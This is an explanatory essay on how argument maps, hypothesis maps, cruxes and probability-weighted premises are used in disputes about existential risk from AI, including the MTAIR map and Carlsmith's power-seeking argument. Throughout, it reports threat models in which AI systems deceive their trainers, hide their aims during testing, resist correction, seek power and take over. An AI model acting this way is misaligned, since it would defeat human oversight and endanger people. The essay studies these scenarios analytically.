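# Argument maps and numbered premises in disagreements about AI risk

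## What argument maps, cruxes and numbered premises are

Argument maps, hypothesis maps and numbered premises lay out a disagreement so that people can examine its parts separately. In an 1826 logic textbook, Archbishop Richard Whately suggested that students draw an argument as a tree, and the legal theorist John Henry Wigmore mapped legal arguments with numbered premises in the early twentieth century. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI have adopted these methods because years of essays had not settled their central dispute.

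That dispute is over whether advanced AI could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. On the worried side, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that systems that surpass people at many critical tasks could learn goals that conflict with human interests, and could learn to deceive their trainers because deception earns higher reward. Well-informed people differ enormously over how likely this is, and some change their own estimates a lot over time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Agreement about how today's systems behave does not seem to settle the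 dispute. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, for example, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" in an essay titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*.

This argument is hard to follow in prose, partly because it is several arguments. Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) separates six, ranging from the danger of systems that single-mindedly maximise something to the danger of people misusing AI. A critic who refutes one may not persuade a believer who relies on another. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a further difficulty in *AMA: Ajeya Cotra, researcher at Open Phil*, an online question-and-answer session. In Cotra's experience, most of the large, lasting disagreements about AI risk come down to judgement calls. People make these by "hard-to-access mental alchemy", and they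 can be tangled up with dozens of background assumptions. An essay states the judgement and a few of the assumptions, and the reader has to guess the rest.

### One argument in three formats

Here is a deliberately crude argument. Developers will build AI systems that pursue long-term goals. Some of those systems will have goals that nobody intended. People will be unable to stop them. So humanity will permanently lose control to AI.

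In an **argument map**, the conclusion sits in a box at the top, with the three premises in boxes underneath. A bracket joins the premises, and a single line runs from it to the conclusion, because none of them gives much reason to expect the catastrophe unless the other two also hold. Reasons that counted independently would each have their own line. Objections also go in boxes. Someone who thinks engineers could switch off a misbehaving system adds that claim, with a line opposing the third premise. Someone else may reply that a capable system would copy itself elsewhere first, and add that claim with a line opposing the objection. The map shows which claim each objection opposes and which parts of the argument would remain if the objection succeeded. It doesn't show how confident anyone is in a premise, so one that almost everybody accepts looks the same as one that almost nobody does.

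In a **hypothesis map**, each claim becomes an open question, and an arrow means that the answer to one question bears on the likely answer to another. The boxes no longer have to add up to a proof. "Will developers build systems with long-term goals?" has an arrow to "Will people be unable to stop them?", since a system with plans has a reason to resist interruption. A new question, "Will AI improve slowly enough for people to learn from their mistakes?", has arrows to both the second and the third claims. The map shows that opinions come in clusters, which the argument map obscures. A person who expects slow progress will tend to be less worried about both claims. But the arrows have no stated strength, so two people could endorse every arrow and still differ tenfold on how likely the conclusion is, and the map wouldn't show why.

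**Numbered premises** with probabilities supply the missing quantities:

1. Developers build AI systems that pursue long-term goals: 0.8.
2. If they do, some of those systems have goals that nobody intended: 0.5.
3. If both of these hold, people fail to stop the systems and lose control permanently: 0.2.

Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8%. The arithmetic depends on the "if" clauses, so whoever estimates the third premise has to assume that the first two are true. A second person who answers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 arrives at 36%, and the two can see that they differ only on whether people could stop the systems. A third who answers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 also arrives at about 8%, so someone who heard only the totals would not know that this person disagrees with the first about every premise.

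The format doesn't show the reasons for each number or the other ways the same disaster could happen. The 8% covers only catastrophes that happen in this way, so anyone who reads it as the total risk is assuming there are no others. Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise report on power-seeking AI is the best-known use of the format in this field.

Even quick estimates can expose inconsistent beliefs. In November 2020 *AGI Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, invited readers to enter probabilities for a set of linked questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that at least matches people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Four of the questions covered the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI, the chance that the world economy would speed up gradually, the chance of catastrophe if the speed-up was gradual, and the chance of catastrophe if it was sudden.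 The first has to equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely each kind of speed-up is. One reader's intuition for one of the four was about 0.41, but the other three answers implied 0.476, and the reader proposed to enter the calculated figure. Another objected that the mismatch shows only that at least one number must change, and that all four should be open to revision.

A second exchange under the same post was about substance. Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of catastrophe at 53%, rising to 93% if the existing community of alignment researchers did nothing more. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its overseer intends.) A commenter worked out that this implied a 43% chance that this small community would solve a problem nobody else would, and only a 7% chance that things would turn out well for any other reason, and questioned putting so much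 faith in one group. Kokotajlo said that his judgements had been quick and intuitive. He stood by the 7% but was less sure about the rest. A third participant then realised they had misread the question as asking about a world in which nobody tried to make AI safe at all, and lowered their estimate. Comparing the numbers therefore raised a real question about who would do the work, but at least one of the original estimates was based on a misreading.

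### Cruxes

A crux is a claim that would change a person's conclusion, or how probable they think it is, if they changed their mind about the claim. People in this field use cruxes to identify which claims are worth arguing about, since laying the claims out does not show this. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, did much to popularise the term in the field.

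In CFAR's "double crux" method, two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about. B must be a claim that would lead either of them to switch sides on A if they switched sides on B. CFAR's example is school uniforms. One person favours them because they believe uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is wishful thinking. If each would switch sides on uniforms after switching sides on this claim, it is a double crux, and they can look for evidence about it. *Double Crux*, Duncan Sabien's version in the CFAR handbook, requires only that B could influence either person to change their mind. Sabien counts the exercise as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about whether the "if" part is true.

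Many disputed claims are not cruxes. Suppose Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and Tom puts it at 15%, and they argue about whether AI will outperform human experts within five years or only after forty. Ana thinks designers do not know how to give a machine the right goals and still will not know in forty years. Tom thinks engineers fix faults as they appear, whatever the decade, so he would still say 15% if Ana convinced him about the date.

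A quicker way to find this out is to ask each person how likely the catastrophe is if the disputed claim is true, and how likely if it is false. The gap between the two answers measures how much the claim matters to that person. On the question of dates, the gap is zero for both Ana and Tom. But both say that the chance of catastrophe is 60% if dangerous faults in an AI system would stay hidden until too late, and 10% if they would not. Ana thinks it 80% likely that the faults would stay hidden, so her overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Tom thinks it 10% likely, so his is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about whether the faults would stay hidden. Dates might still be a crux for somebody else, such as a person who believes that safety research needs another thirty years.

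Opinions seldom rest on a single crux. CFAR allows for cases where neither person can find one and each has "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", which sounds much closer to Cotra's description of AI-risk disputes. Sabien also says that the technique "has yet to receive formal study". One commenter on the handbook likened a discussion with several practitioners to people who know no medicine debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. The participants searched their own beliefs for a testable claim when, in the commenter's view, they should have consulted a textbook. The complaint is fair, though no textbook exists for much of the dispute about AI.

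### Cottier and Shah's map of the field

In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, tried to find the cruxes in a whole research field, as double crux does for two people. Many writers had already clarified individual arguments for AI risk, but Cottier and Shah thought the field still lacked an account of why someone would favour one argument over another. They drew a hypothesis map that links disputed questions to the scenarios and research approaches that different answers favour.

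A reader starts at a question, answers it and follows the arrow marked "Yes" or "No" to what that answer supports, which may be another question, a way for things to go wrong or a line of research. A reader who thinks the question is not yet fit to answer can choose "Defer." Cottier and Shah wrote their reasoning next to some arrows and told readers who disagree with it not to follow those arrows blindly.

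In the box "Agentive AGI?", for example, the question is whether the first AGI will be best understood as a single agent pursuing a goal without limit. The answer depends partly on whether such agents would have a worthwhile advantage over other designs, and whether one integrated system outperforms a collection of specialised modules. It also depends on whether an agent could emerge by accident from something people built for another purpose, much as natural selection, which favours reproduction, produced humans who pursue pleasure instead. Some researchers would defer judgement here because they think nobody yet understands agency well enough.

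A reader who answers yes has reason to worry about what the map labels "Incorrigible goal-directed superintelligence", a system far more capable than people that pursues its goal and resists correction. The answer also affects another box, "Inconspicuous failure?", which is about whether a catastrophic failure would be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate. Ana and Tom disagreed about more or less this claim. The case for yes is fairly strong with a goal-directed system, because it may find a way around any ordinary safeguard and has an incentive to behave well until it no longer needs to. From there the map leads to a research aim, "(Near) proof-level assurance of alignment", because if the first serious failure could be both invisible and final, researchers need something close to a guarantee beforehand. Cottier and Shah associate the belief in inconspicuous failure most with the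 Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California.

A reader who answers no may expect what Eric Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, a broad collection of task-specific systems that together have superhuman abilities. Failures would then be more likely to be visible and survivable, so a more relaxed approach, labeled "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go" on the map, becomes reasonable. Two researchers who disagree about whether to work on proofs or on experiments can trace their positions back to this question, and may find that their disagreement is about agency.

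Cottier and Shah acknowledged that their map does not break arguments down exhaustively or cover every key hypothesis in the field. Its arrows stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations", not logical implication. Cottier and Shah also left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This keeps the map readable but limits it to disputes among people who already accept those premises, so an outsider who rejects orthogonality will not find that disagreement on it.

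A reader commenting on the post pointed out other gaps. The map deals only with accidents, so it omits deliberate misuse of AI and the chance that AI makes another catastrophe, such as nuclear war, more likely. It also leaves out non-technical questions, above all whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure. That last omission is curious, because Shah had relied on this point in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an interview held nine days before the map appeared. He guessed there that, even without further effort from people focused on the long-term future, there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans. The commenter quoted one of his reasons from AI Impacts' summary, that researchers will correct safety problems when they find them, whereas many at MIRI expect superficial patches. The person who replied agreed that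 this was a real crux, and explained the map's scope partly by personal interest and partly by how little anyone had written about misuse.

The missing arrows are harder to interpret. When asked about one link a few months later, the map's makers could no longer say for certain why they had drawn it, and they had left out another because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". A missing arrow can therefore mean that two questions are unrelated, or that their connection was considered too weak to include. In October 2021 another reader listed several arrows that seemed obviously missing, such as one showing that useful AI services should make it easier to correct course. This reader had begun rebuilding the map in software that could attach a probability to each box, but paused to ask whether a newer version existed. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR)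 was already working on one. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a larger map that builds on Cottier and Shah's and can include probability estimates.

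## The MTAIR project's map of hypotheses about AI risk

Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the MTAIR project. The laboratory funded the project's first year, when it was called "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", and people from outside the laboratory volunteered. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, supported later work. Ben Cottier, who had drawn the 2019 map with Rohin Shah, joined the team, and Shah commented on drafts.

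The team published a sequence of eight posts, beginning in 2021, and a summary report in June 2022. Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), the index to the posts, describes the project's aims as mapping how the cruxes in the debate relate to each other and turning that map into software that can take probabilities as inputs. The team also hoped to use readers' comments as a rough form of expert consultation. Eth's post *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence* was written partly for people who cannot see why well-informed researchers disagree so much, or who want to form a view but don't know what to consider.

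### How to read the map

The team drew the map in Analytica, a commercial program for building decision models. An oval or rounded box, called a variable node, holds a disputed claim or an uncertain quantity. A box with a bold outline is a module, which opens to show a smaller map. Small squares marked AND, OR or NOT combine claims.

An arrow from A to B in a hypothesis map doesn't necessarily mean that A causes B. For example, one arrow runs from the date when advanced AI arrives to the number of scientific breakthroughs still needed to build it. The date can't cause the number, but anyone who learned that advanced AI was three years away should conclude that few breakthroughs remained. Martin and Eth note in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) that this logic may feel backwards.

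This convention works better for a map of opinions than for a guide to decisions. Someone choosing a policy needs to know what it would cause, and the map doesn't mark which arrows are causal.

The map is also a directed acyclic graph, so its arrows never lead back to where they started. A computer can therefore calculate each node from the nodes before it, but the map handles feedback loops badly. For instance, early AI systems might enlarge the economy, which would pay for more hardware and so lead to better AI. The team acknowledged leaving this loop out.

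### From hardware to catastrophe

Most of the map concerns the arrival and effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defines HLMI as machines that can, individually or together, do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or quickly learn to do them. The team avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" because many readers think those terms assume something about what intelligence is or what advanced AI will be like.

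The inputs, including progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI research, are on the left of the top-level diagram. The hardware module mostly divides the likely budget of an HLMI project by the price of computation, year by year. The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project as of 2021 and could reach about 1% of the richest country's GDP if a government treated HLMI as the United States treated the Apollo programme.

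Other modules estimate what each route to HLMI would require, whether scaled-up deep learning, simulated evolution or a digital copy of a brain. In the model, HLMI arrives on the earliest date when any route has both its hardware and its software. The team noticed that this rule introduces two opposite errors. Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to select one that is too early, while using the date when a route's last requirement is met tends to make that route's date too late. The team did not know which error was larger and corrected for neither.

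Another input, "Analogies and General Priors on Intelligence", is about how hard it is to make a system slightly more intelligent once it is near the human level. Nobody can observe this yet, so people argue from human evolution, the brain, human culture and the history of AI. The module uses a naive Bayes classifier to combine these arguments, weighting each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if improvements were easy than if they were hard.

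Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at 50% for "easy" and thinks a uniform structure across the brain's cortex is twice as likely if "easy" is true as if it is false. Learning that the cortex is uniform would raise the reader's estimate to 67%, and a second finding of equal strength would raise it to 80%. The method lets a neuroscientist judge whether the cortex is uniform while somebody else judges how much that matters for AI. But the classifier is "naive" because it treats the findings as independent, which looks doubtful here. The module uses both a uniform cortex and a small human genome as evidence that the brain has a simple design, so counting each in full could exaggerate the case for "easy".

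The middle of the map covers the paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the speed of progress afterwards, and learned optimization. Learned optimization is the possibility that training produces a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. These topics feed into a module for misaligned HLMI. Misalignment requires that HLMI arises, that nobody finds a way to align it beforehand, and that people cannot correct its faults as they go.

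The map has two final outputs. In "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", one project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to neutralise any opposition) and uses it in a way that causes an existential catastrophe. In "Loss of Control", nobody gains that much power. Human influence may fade as AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want, or many influence-seeking systems may fail together. Loss of Control could also happen without technical misalignment, if people with conflicting interests use obedient AI to compete until they have destroyed most of what they value.

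### Following one chain

The team illustrates how disagreements connect with an example that starts with whether HLMI will be an agent that pursues goals. If it is, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design successors. People disagree separately about whether it could succeed, and the answer affects how fast AI could improve and therefore how likely a catastrophe is.

Opening the takeoff modules shows what the middle of this chain depends on. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines an intelligence explosion as HLMI speeding up AI progress until the rate of improvement is nearly vertical over a large range. Better software produces an explosion if three conditions hold:

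- Each improvement is not drastically harder to find than the last.
- Intelligence has no upper limit just above the human level.
- The main constraint on progress is the intelligence of the researchers, not something like the time that physical experiments take.

Hardware offers another route, in which HLMI systems design better chips, those chips run more HLMI systems, and the additional systems speed up chip design further. Agency is not a condition for either route. HLMI can by definition do almost any research job, so people could tell it to improve AI. The first link in the team's example therefore seems weaker than the overview suggests, although agency does appear later in the chain.

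In the model, an explosion makes economic growth roughly hyperbolic, with each doubling of the economy taking less time than the one before. Without an explosion, the economy moves to a new steady rate of growth, which Martin and Eth estimate mainly from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Those precedents alone would suggest that the economy might double every few days or weeks.

Fast growth raises the risk because it gives people less time to notice and correct a misbehaving system, and because it can let the leading project pull further ahead of its rivals. One part of the map estimates how long a project would need to outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. If a project began with 1% of the world economy and doubled every month while the rest didn't grow, it would pass 50% in about seven months. The model then compares that period with the project's lead over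 its competitors. A takeover should require at most half the world's output, since historical leaders have seized countries with far less.

A project that could take over might not try to. In the map, an attempt is more likely if the HLMI seeks influence, which depends partly on whether the HLMI is an agent. This branch leads to catastrophe if the project both gains a decisive advantage and is misaligned, whether the misalignment is in the machine or in the people directing it.

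The takeoff modules also show where well-known writers disagree. Martin and Eth applied them to the public views of MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, alignment researcher Paul Christiano and economist Robin Hanson, and to the position of a generic sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI, without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
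| Growth afterwards | Hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings | Hyperbolic, with intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparably powerful systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this reading, Yudkowsky and Christiano, who are often cast as opponents on the speed of takeoff, both expect an intelligence explosion. They differ over whether a sudden jump comes first and whether a few projects end up with most of the power. Arguing about whether AI can improve itself would therefore not address their disagreement.

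However, the table depends on a large simplification, because the model treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as more or less the same thing. In a long comment under the post, the team gave the example of a language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99% to 99.9% when its developers add computing power. Progress is smooth by that measure, but the better model might be able to plan over a year instead of a day, and so run a company when its predecessor could only write news articles. Two people who both expect this could still give opposite answers when asked whether there will be a sudden jump.

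### The plan for adding probabilities

In the project's second phase, experts would supply probabilities for the nodes, and users could replace them with their own. The software would run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which each run draws an answer for every node using probabilities that depend on the answers already drawn. The share of runs that end in catastrophe would be the estimated risk. A funder could change one assumption, such as the pace of hardware progress, and see how the value of a research programme changed. The team also planned to include meta-uncertainty. The model would use a spread of values where experts were unsure of a probability, and would allow for the unreliability of long-range forecasts and for mistakes in the map.

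Before asking for probabilities, the team wanted to know whether experts used terms the same way. Researchers disagree about what counts as a "mesa-optimizer", the product of learned optimization, so they may be answering different questions when they estimate the probability that one will emerge. People who are not already worried about the issue may be unable to give a useful answer, and leaving them out would bias the results.

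The team's remedy was pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An interviewer gives an expert cards with terms from AI safety and asks the expert to group them in whatever way seems useful. The expert explains the groupings aloud, adds cards for missing terms and duplicates any card that belongs in two piles. The interviewer asks how the groups are related and whether other people would agree. Comparing several experts' piles should show where their concepts conflict.

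When the team described this method, they had tried it only on themselves and had no good way to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion. They had also not settled which experts to choose, since the people who know AI best may not be the best forecasters.

### What the team finished, and what readers questioned

The posts and the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, provided a preliminary map, explanations of its parts and an initial software version. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, an undated case study by the maker of the Analytica software, describes the work behind that report as qualitative. It says the second phase is under way, with Englander and the company's own staff trying to quantify some elements. In 2023 the team published a probabilistic model of Carlsmith's much smaller argument.

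Some of the qualitative map was also unfinished. The posts did not cover the module on whether HLMI will be an agent, because the team was still working on it. The part on safety research was the roughest, because when the team tried to map the disagreement over MIRI's theoretical work on highly reliable agents, it found that people disagreed about what the debate was about. It published three possible accounts of the disagreement, but the discussion that followed reached no consensus. The team then substituted a simpler diagram about whether the research was possible, how hard it was and whether it would finish before HLMI arrived. The team could not map the original dispute without more agreement among the participants, even though hypothesis maps are meant to help with disputes of this kind.

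Readers found similar problems in individual nodes. One said it was unclear whether the claim that machine learning "exhibits easy marginal intelligence improvements" referred to today's methods or to those that would eventually produce HLMI. Two people might both expect a fast takeoff, but only the one who thinks the key insight has already happened would accept the claim about today's methods. The team mostly agreed, and replied that later modules would separate the different ways a jump could happen.

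Another reader suggested training a neural network to imitate recordings of brain activity, a route to HLMI that the map lacked. An author replied that a category for other methods covered it, which they called a "cop-out answer", and then conceded that the model handled intermediate approaches poorly.

The same reader suggested that other species as intelligent as humans might have evolved on Earth and left no technology. If so, simulating the evolution of intelligence would take less computing power than people assume. The author thought it very unlikely that such species had existed, and added that even ten of them would lower the estimate only by a factor of ten. This reply is more useful than a bare denial because it shows that the dispute hardly matters to an estimate already uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

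The map was also hard to access. One admirer thought the sequence was underrated because it was long and dense, and wanted an interactive website where people could enter their own numbers. The team replied that it had already built a dashboard but was saving it for the second phase, and that Analytica's web version was clunky. A later reader could not find the expandable version or a legible picture of the whole map. Editing the full model also required an expensive licence.

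### AMTAIR: extracting maps with language models

Building such a map by hand takes a lot of expert time. Valentin Meyer's May 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to automate much of this work. AMTAIR turns a written argument into a Bayesian network, a directed acyclic graph with a table of probabilities at each node.

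The software first converts documents to a standard format and picks out the passages that contain arguments. A language model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, then lists the claims in ArgDown, an indented text format that shows which claims influence which. A person can check this structure before any probabilities are added. Next, the software generates a question for every probability the network needs, and the answers go into BayesDown, an extension of ArgDown. Ordinary code checks that the arrows between claims form no loops, builds the network and displays it as an interactive diagram.

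Meyer demonstrates the steps on a textbook example. In the input, rain wets the grass, a sprinkler also wets it, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. AMTAIR produces three nodes and three arrows, including the easily missed arrow from rain to the sprinkler. It also turns "usually don't" into a probability of about 1% that the sprinkler runs in the rain. The structure is right, but the number is questionable, since many people would use "usually" for something that happens four times out of five. The error from translating such words into numbers could easily be larger than a disagreement about AI risk.

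Meyer also reports that the system successfully extracted Carlsmith's argument and that it reduces weeks of manual work to minutes. This speed would make it practical to compare many authors' arguments, which MTAIR's small team could hardly do by hand. But an extraction is useful only if the network matches what the author believes, and Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and its validation as preliminary. Two runs on the same text can also produce slightly different structures or probabilities, so an apparent disagreement between two authors might come from the software.

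A more serious problem is that hardly any essay supplies the conditional probabilities AMTAIR needs. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs eight, one for each combination of answers, and a claim that depends on ten needs 1,024. AMTAIR fills the gaps by assuming maximum uncertainty, which means 50% for a yes-or-no claim with no other information. Meyer calls such estimates conservative, but 50% is a strong opinion about whether a particular disaster will happen, and the essay's author may never have held it.

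## Carlsmith's six premises and the probability they yield

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) reduced the case for catastrophe to six premises and gave each a probability, whereas MTAIR's map is large and mostly has no numbers. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, hoped the probabilities would make disagreement more productive, but warned readers to hold them "very lightly".

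The argument is about APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands the world well enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The worry depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any objective. If that is right, a system with a flawed objective has a reason to acquire power and to resist anyone who tries to stop it.

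Each premise assumes that the ones before it are true:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
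5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying gives 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The third premise is the hardest to interpret. It covers only the circumstances a deployed system would meet. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek unintended power under any circumstances, because machine learning selects systems for their behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. But developers can limit the circumstances a deployed system meets, restrict its abilities and train heavily against any power-seeking they observe. The premise also requires the flawed systems to look good enough to deploy. They might, if they hid their aims during testing, or if they were so profitable that a company knowingly took the risk.

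The fourth premise's threshold, a trillion dollars of damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first, so the premise requires that people fail to respond to them adequately. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because people might still respond effectively after damage on that scale.

Carlsmith describes the total as unstable. Low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The total is also a lower bound, because it leaves out cases such as somebody building APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these cases.

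In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, gives a double-digit percentage chance that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That figure has no deadline and isn't tied to the six premises, so it can't be compared directly with the original 5%.

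The first two premises look stronger than they did in 2021. Carlsmith doubted the second premise mainly because specialised systems might do long tasks without planning or strategic awareness, but companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out such tasks. These agents are weaker evidence for the first premise, which also requires superhuman performance at tasks that bring power. Even if both premises were certain, Carlsmith's product would rise only to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what happens after people have a reason to build these systems.

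### Where reviewers and superforecasters disagree

Open Philanthropy asked outside researchers to review the draft and supply their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) collects the responses, including numbers from twelve reviewers. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions, almost the same questions. They first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the medians that October in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

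| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Reviewers, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 10% to over 99% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% to 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% to 80% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 25% | 10% to 95% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | below 1% to 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 50% to 98% |
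| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% to over 77% |

The reviewers' ranges for premises 2 to 6 leave out Nate Soares of MIRI, who mainly used a three-premise version. The range for premise 6 also omits an answer below 0.1% that may come from a misreading.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, against Carlsmith's 21%. But if all three are true, Carlsmith's estimates for the last three premises imply about a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' imply about 0.5%. They differ most on whether a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith considers eight times as likely as the superforecasters do. They also differ on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question, and so a poor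 one to defer to forecasters on.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The superforecasters also gave an 80% probability to APS systems by 2070 but only 40% to AGI by then. The definitions differ, so the two answers don't contradict each other, but Carlsmith doubted whether the definitions differ enough to explain the gap.

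The reviewers disagreed most about alignment difficulty and disempowerment, though some also disagreed sharply about timing. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both put the overall probability at 2%, but Wallace gave 10% to the first premise and 95% to the fourth, while the engineer gave 90% to the first and 10% to the fourth. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the same probabilities as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4, but was two to three times lower on each of the others, which brought the overall probability to 0.5%. Rohin Shah came closest to Carlsmith's overall probability, getting 3% without looking at Carlsmith's figures and then revising it to about 4% in the Alignment Newsletter.

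David Thorstad, the philosopher with the lowest overall estimate, rejected the argument at an earlier step, giving the third premise a probability of 0.1%. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the power-seeking argument. This would undermine several premises at once, because if advanced systems generally have little reason to seek power, safe ones are easier to build and the later disasters are less likely.

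"Warning shots", AI failures bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive, are a major issue for Soares, who is near the other extreme. He expects few of them, because a system capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any they get, since the coronavirus pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but he thought a rogue AI killing 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international coordination. He was also considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because trillion-dollar failures and total disempowerment might occur together more often than he had assumed.

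### Long conjunctions and low totals

Some reviewers thought the six-step format itself lowered the overall probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will tend towards a total of 1 in 2ⁿ. With six steps that is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and with three it is 12.5%. This happens partly because people are reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, and partly because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already turned out true.

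Soares's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and got too low a probability. If Trump survived the early stages, he was probably a better campaigner than Silver had thought, so his chances in the later stages should have gone up. Similarly, if AI developers have deployed dangerous systems despite years of warnings, that is evidence that they will handle the next stage badly too.

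The estimates give this objection some support. Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Soares got 77% from three premises and 69% from a quick attempt at six. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate, though the median total doesn't have to equal the product of the median answers, even if everyone multiplies correctly. But Carlsmith's own three-premise version still gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). This is weak evidence against the objection, because Carlsmith was trying to keep the versions consistent.

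Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of six ways humanity might avoid this kind of catastrophe, and got a 95% chance that it would. Soares replied that this changed nothing, because any one of the six would still be enough. A real test would be an argument in which humanity survives only if several things all go right. For example, survival might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent, safety-conscious research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%.

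Eli Lifland, whose total was 30%, similarly thinks people should approach AI as players approach a strategy board game, by aiming for positions from which they can expect to win. Humanity has to reach a state in which nobody deploys a dangerous system, because even if one disaster is avoided, another company could build such a system the following year. Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to underestimate how many actors this involves.

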